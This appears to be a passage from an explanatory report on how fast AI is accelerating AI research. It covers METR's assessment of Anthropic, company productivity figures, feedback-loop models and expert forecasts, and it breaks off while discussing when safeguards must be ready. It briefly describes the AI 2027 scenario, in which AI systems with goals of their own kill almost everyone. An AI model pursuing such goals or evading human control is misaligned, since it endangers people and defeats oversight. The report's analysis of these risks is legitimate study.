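Most of the calculations so far begin when AI systems do all AI R&D. No company has reached that point, but AI systems already do a good part of the work, and any effect on the pace of progress should show up in the companies' records. The most thorough attempt to find this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

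### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

About two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens, which they mostly used for data analysis.

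The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Steady progress on the index is a straight line, so "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year. METR compared the slope from March 2024 to October 2025 with the slope since then. The last column of the table converts each result into months of progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Progress in one year, in months at the old pace |
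|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24 (16 to 36) |

The 95% interval is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range in the second row comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't distinguish a barely noticeable acceleration from a near-tripling using the scores alone.

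The result for all developers fits poorly with the main estimate, and METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison with them misleading.

Unreleased models strongly influenced the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with the same slope before and after. Later internal models make a lasting change of slope more plausible. Including the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

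A one-off increase in model size could also explain the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, raised this possibility because leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger tier, but it found no reliable compute figures to check. METR, which had internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Two other doubts remain. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase, and its models are now close to the top score on many of the benchmarks.

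### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

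AI may speed up research by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, though the reasons may differ between teams.

AI still mostly helped people do research. It could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

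### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

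In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion because a shortage of experimental compute is the leading reason to expect the feedback loop to fail. However, Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

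METR disclosed several other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's staff worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

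In METR's favour, its team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's estimates were closer to METR's result. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

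### What the companies count

The companies publish much larger numbers than METR's, and at least one much smaller one. They measure different things.

Anthropic has mostly reported figures on coding. In June 2026 it said that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter the figure was over 45 times, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to an October securities filing reported by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, compared with under 1% in February.

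OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) counted tasks that its staff handed to AI agents. Google DeepMind looked at overall progress, measured by the growth of its internal capability index, and found no significant speed-up, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% of code in September 2026 | Who wrote the code, whatever it was worth |
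| Anthropic | Over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Volume of code |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI R&D work in August 2026 | Work under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March | Tasks that staff chose to hand over |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up as of October 2026 | Growth of an internal capability index |

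Volume of code is the weakest of these measures. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If the two code figures are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold within a quarter, but nothing suggests that Anthropic's models started improving five times as fast. AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it, including code for experiments that would not previously have been worth the effort.

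OpenAI's figure is more informative because each task had to be finished. But it is an average, and success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The figure will also understate progress if staff give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if staff learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

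Tests with fixed tasks avoid that problem. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's results on one in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast as the original in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a large gain on one well-defined task, and earlier sections gave reasons to expect AI to master that kind of task first.

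Google DeepMind's result is the only one in the table that measures the same kind of thing as METR's, so the two do conflict. AI wrote most of Google's production code too, but the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

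On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He meant only that AI helps to build its successors, and he gave no new measurement. His remark sounds quite different from the earlier report and may reflect real change since October, but the two are also compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work needed just to keep progress steady.

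### Code, tasks and capability growth

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate was accurate, the rate of capability growth might still have only doubled.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

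1. Capability comes from better algorithms multiplied by training compute. Training compute is not growing any faster, so algorithms must supply the whole increase. If each used to contribute half of progress, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a factor of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If they matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must improve by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
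3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the speed-up of labour at perhaps ten times.

A tenfold speed-up here is as though each researcher thought, read and talked ten times as fast, living through ten days for every day outside the company. That is more than the company would gain by hiring ten people for every current employee.

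Cotra finds it striking that the answer is so close to the staff's 12, but the match depends on the assumptions. If labour counts for a third of research instead of half, the square in the second step becomes a cube and the range becomes 8 to 27. If hiring or easier progress caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks, the required speed-up falls. The calculation is more useful for showing why the three kinds of number differ. An engineer can produce 45 times as much code and finish research tasks ten times as fast while the company's models improve only twice as fast, because new code still has to be used in experiments, which need chips and only sometimes produce findings.

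This also means that people's estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence about the feedback loop. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated R&D was low. In a May review, METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

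### Research questions without an answer key

The strongest evidence against imminent full automation is the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio describes, in which AI agents failed badly at the parts that needed judgement. These "shadow evaluations" test research ability better than most benchmarks because the agents could not have learned the answers from published papers, and the authors who graded them had worked on the same questions. Those authors may undervalue a good approach that differs from their own, but that can't easily explain why agents persisted with approaches that were failing.

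Cunningham and colleagues report other evidence of a similar division of labour. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. A study of four attempts at fully autonomous research found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. However, in a large 2025 study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

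The 64% figure is consistent with the shadow evaluations because it covers single decisions, not whole projects. Both are also compatible with METR's assessment, since agents can double the pace of progress by doing the rest of the work quickly while people choose the questions and notice the dead ends. The shadow evaluations matter more for what happens next, because the tasks the agents failed at would come to limit progress.

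### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubled pace does not mean that the acceleration of AI progress has become self-sustaining, which would require progress to keep speeding up without growth in staff or computing power. Both were growing at Anthropic during the period METR studied. In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how far away self-sustaining acceleration was.

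They multiply three quantities:

r × e × s > 1

- r is the returns to research effort, which they set at 1.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort when AI models improve by one ECI point. This is the unknown.
- s is how much the ECI rises when algorithms become more efficient. They set it at 6.5, based on how models' scores have risen with training compute. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency.

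With those values, e must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose a new model is one point better and makes research 15% more productive. The extra research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to gain another point. If each point raises research productivity by more than 15%, each gain is larger than the last, and if it adds less, the gains shrink.

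Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its whole research effort 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. For the average to reach 15%, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

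### How much weight the 9% and the 15% can bear

The 9% is probably too high as an average. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research explains that the fourfold claim would be literally true only if Anthropic were indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them in exchange for staff who did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, at four times their normal speed. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Technical workers surveyed by METR self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be 4.4% a point.

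Employees' productivity is also only part of research effort. If labour and experiments each count for half, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research effort, which is again about 4.4% a point. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8, but this matters less. The answer would be 10% a point if the correct gap were 14 points, and 8% if it were 18.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table uses several estimates of that rate cited by Cunningham and colleagues and keeps their other assumptions.

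| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research effort (r) | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

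If the tenfold estimate in the last row is right, a 9% gain would be enough. If algorithms improve much more slowly without larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, AI would have to help far more than anyone has reported. The difference between 9% and 15% is small compared with this uncertainty.

The same paper also uses a method that doesn't rely on employees' answers. Older research implies that making a model one ECI point better is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If running AI models accounts for a quarter of research spending, one point adds roughly 4% to 8% to research effort. For one point to add 15%, running models would have to account for at least half of spending. Companies don't publish that share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold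 in six months. By October its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

An average since early 2025 could hide a sharp rise in how much the latest models add, which is what matters now. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring and a twelvefold one in October. If both were accurate, productivity tripled in about half a year. That would exceed 15% per point if the best internal models gained fewer than eight points over the same period, or fewer than four if labour is only half of research. But the company asked the two questions differently and neither answer is reliable, so the comparison only illustrates how quickly the verdict could change.

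In light of the assessment, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that better models increase research labour much more than he had believed, because Anthropic seems to have gained a lot of additional research labour from about two years' worth of ECI progress. The more one doubts that AI caused the speed-up, the more one should conclude that progress has become easier, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster. Either a larger boost to research labour from better models or easier progress would strengthen the loop.

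The results are less informative about how much computing power limits progress. If extra labour were almost useless without faster growth in compute, Anthropic's progress could hardly have doubled. But Davidson thinks a more moderate limit is plausible, in which a shortage of compute for experiments stops the acceleration at several times today's pace. METR's data can't test that, because Anthropic hasn't reached such a pace. Anthropic's training runs were also still growing, so the data can't show how many of its new algorithms would have worked without larger runs.

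## What forecasters and AI researchers expect

METR's work at Anthropic showed how fast AI was progressing in October 2026, but the date of an intelligence explosion has to be forecast. Forecasters extend a trend, model the feedback loop, or ask experts.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Past values of some measure, and the level at which AI could take over research | A date for reaching that level | Which level the forecaster picks, and whether doublings get shorter |
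| Modelling the feedback loop | Estimates of how research effort, compute and AI abilities affect progress | A range of dates, and the length of the explosion | How quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments |
| Asking experts | A definition of the event and a group of people | Probabilities and median dates | Who answers, and how the question defines the event |

Only a model of the feedback loop contains a mechanism for an intelligence explosion. A trend line may show when AI could take over research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards. Survey respondents may rely on trends, models or intuition.

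### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, mixes all three methods. This scenario, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors in 2025, describes an intelligence explosion month by month. A fictional American company has nearly automated coding by early 2027. China steals its best model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. In about a year, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and just manages to keep its AI safe.

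The year 2027 was closer to the authors' mode, the single most likely year, than to their central estimate, although many readers took it for the latter. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode and median can differ by years because an intelligence explosion could come much later than expected but not much earlier. For the same reason, subtracting one median date from another gives a misleading estimate of the time between two events. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said his medians for automated coding and for AI that outperforms top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

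The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has revised its dates repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind AI 2027 had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August, and after METR's assessment of Anthropic it moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher up to 2027.

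The group's forecasts shifted by several years within twelve months, which is a large change when the event may be only a few years away. The group deserves credit for publishing these shifts, but they show how little the data constrain the date.

### The assumptions behind the dates

The original method extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level at which AI could replace human programmers. The result depends heavily on the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, which METR warned about in its list of limitations.

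The simplified calculation in the table shows why. It starts from METR's November figures, a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon needed to automate coding | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | April 2028 | October 2028 | April 2029 |
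| 125 working years | February 2029 | November 2030 | June 2034 |

The setting changes the date by only a year if a one-year horizon is enough, but by more than five years if AI needs a 125-year horizon. Nobody knows which horizon is right, and in August the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

The group therefore added two other methods. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. If u is today's uplift, D is the doubling time and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is:

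D × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months. Both estimates rely heavily on judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after the group allowed for Mythos Preview being unusually strong. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. The next table varies the inputs within the range of evidence he considered, counting from August 2026.

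| Coding uplift today | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (his rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (his median) | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey in April) | 3.5 months | 9 months | Spring 2027 |

The group's full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement, so it gives earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median under the uplift method was October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's August post.

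The third method relies on a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. It also assumes that a leading AI company's revenue will keep growing tenfold for every 15 points its models gain on the ECI. This method is the most indirect of the three because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have favoured values that fitted their existing views. They also adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

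Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that how long the explosion lasts depends by far the most on how fast AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Kokotajlo had set this rate at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version, with nothing else changed, lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75. In August Lifland raised his value to 2.3 because of unpublished tests of research taste. Early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. It is hard to extend this finding to whole projects, because agents given real research questions chose hypotheses badly.

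Since August, the group has also assumed in its forecasts that AI will develop as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow development, missed dates won't prove the forecasts wrong.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They included questions about how AI would speed up research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, what would signal one, and whether companies would release AI capable of such research.

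Seventeen researchers described a similar path, from coding assistants to AI that handles parts of a project, and then to AI that runs whole research cycles. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI.

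Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said decades of broken promises had made their culture sceptical, so that someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Each group also had a reason to distrust the other's judgement, since believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which need to impress investors, and academics see less of the newest systems.

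The interviewees named several early signs, and some of these can now be compared with events:

- **Coding ability**, which eight people mentioned. One company researcher estimated that AI was about five doublings away from a 40-hour time horizon. At the four months per doubling he or she assumed, that would take until spring 2027. METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026, though based on new tasks, is only about half a doubling short.
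- **Demonstrations of autonomous research**, which five people mentioned. One example was AI training a modest language model from start to finish with little human help.
- **Better training methods invented by AI.** A PhD student expected these within one or two years. In October 2026, METR found only "signs of life" at Anthropic for this kind of contribution.
- **Secrecy.** A forecasting researcher would take it as a sign of a fast take-off if companies used their most advanced systems only internally.

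The paper gives two different figures for how many participants expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The abstract gives 17 of 25, while the detailed results give half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

The percentages are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, and the reasons people gave are more useful. Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject, found ten of the 25 through personal contacts, and had an AI model classify some of the answers.

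### What experts and superforecasters expect

Surveys with more people and fixed questions have usually produced later dates. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2047.

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress will accelerate. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it. If effective compute had been growing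 tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to meet this threshold.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row suggests that a single test result could remove most of the disagreement about speed, but it could not do the same for disagreement about the consequences. The participants also estimated the chance of extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' all below 0.5%, and a large gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most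 of the upheaval. With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed any of these medians.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled makes a threefold acceleration seem more plausible. But the finding covers only one company and uses a different measure and baseline, and the doubling has not lasted two years. The last two-year period that would count begins in January 2027.

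The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May survey. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

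Headlines about "AGI by 2050" omit the forecast's condition. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), with AGI becoming more likely than not several years later.

That is decades after the AI Futures Project's dates. Part of the gap arises because the two groups forecast different things. An Automated Coder only has to write software, while the panel's AGI must compete in every office job. But the panel also expects slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. Roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

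Superforecasters may be starting to expect faster AI progress than experts do, which would reverse the usual pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an earlier survey about AI R&D, found that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts for AGI and for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability, which superforecasters expected in 2028 and experts expected in 2030.

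### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Several forecasts from 2025 and 2026 can already be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year | 27 hours in November | About right |
| Cotra, February 2026: over 100 hours by the end of the year | 27 hours in November | Too fast, on the new tasks |
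| Expert panel, spring 2026: a 3.4-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |
| Expert panel, 2025: a 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Too slow |
| AI 2027: overall pace of progress | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace by August 2026, according to the authors | Too fast |
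| AI 2027: China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |

On 14 January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the original forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra also argued that people can divide most very long projects into shorter pieces, so AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size.

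Cotra's original forecast, which extended the long-run trend and added a little for recent acceleration, was much closer to METR's November measurement than the forecast that replaced it. METR's newer tasks are harder, so the horizon on the original kind of task may be longer than 27 hours. Still, Cotra more than quadrupled the forecast largely because of one estimate with a very wide error margin.

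AI 2027 did better on the feedback loop than its overall grade suggests. It predicted that AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. According to METR's October figures, Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. These figures imply that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The effect on software alone was probably larger, because training compute also contributes to progress. The scenario may therefore have been only a few months early, at least for Anthropic.

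Sceptics have made errors too. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. Just over a year later, publicly available models could complete checkable tasks that take a skilled person days. Erdil's more important claim, that automating research would not bring enormous progress without more compute, is still untested.

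### Why a good record is weak evidence about an explosion

Kokotajlo has one of the best long-range forecasting records in the field. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, he anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step, US chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. That judgement comes from someone who co-wrote AI 2027, but anyone can check the successes, and they are a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about AI in general.

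Most benchmark results provide little evidence about what happens once AI does the research, because an exponential, an S-curve and the start of an explosion can look the same for years. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. Suppose one forecaster gives an explosion by 2030 a 40% chance and another gives it 4%. If both thought a horizon of about 27 hours in late 2026 was equally likely with or without a later explosion, reaching it gives neither a reason to change their forecast.

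Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so their records are little help in deciding which group to trust when they disagree about the long run, as they did sharply in METR's pilot.

Kokotajlo also uses AI 2027 to make new forecasts. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Stretching the schedule is reasonable for the chapters on gradual automation, because events have tested them. The later chapters assume strong feedback after automation, which events have tested less thoroughly. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research, or of what happens when there are too few chips for the extra research labour, are better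 tests of that assumption because rival models of this feedback imply different results.

### The range of current forecasts

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that his median for full automation of AI R&D was the end of 2028. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. In early September 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. The rows in the table cover different events, so different dates do not necessarily mean that forecasters disagree.

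| Who | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI does all AI R&D | 10% in 2026, and much more likely over the next three to five years | February 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | AI does all AI R&D | Median: end of 2028 | July 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Median: mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Median: two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten | Early 2026 |
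| Metaculus | AGI | Median: February 2033 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the large panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median: 2047 | Spring 2026 |
| Experts on the large panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median: 2050 | Spring 2026 |

Lifland gives a 20% chance that AI will take more than about ten years to go from automating coding to superintelligence. His estimate matters because he co-wrote AI 2027, the best-known intelligence-explosion scenario. The slower path would leave far more time to react than AI 2027 does.

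People who expect no explosion rarely give dates or probabilities. Thorstad and Chollet argue that diminishing returns and bottlenecks will keep progress from running away. Narayanan expects the need for real-world data to limit the speed of progress, and Erdil finds that persuasive. None of them has named a level of acceleration that would prove them wrong, so nobody can score their views as they can score Cotra's or Kokotajlo's. The closest thing to a numerical forecast on their side comes from the superforecasters in METR's pilot, whose median forecast was an 8% chance that progress would triple for a two-year period before 2029.

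## Why an uncertain threshold matters for when controls must be ready

Governments and companies can't wait for forecasters to agree on a date, because most safeguards take months or years to put in place. A control arrives in time only if this condition holds:

warning ≥ lead time

The threshold is the point at which people need a safety measure, such as the full automation of AI R&D or the first AI system that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Lead time is the time between deciding on the measure and having it in force and working. Warning is the time between that decision and the threshold.

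Early signs help only once someone has measured them and decided to act. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 60% in eleven weeks.

### An 18-month safeguard

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to prepare and must be working before AI reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year. If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(18/D) in that time, so work on the safeguard must start before the horizon reaches 2,000 / 2^(18/D) hours. The dates in the table are calculated from METR's 27-hour horizon in November 2026.

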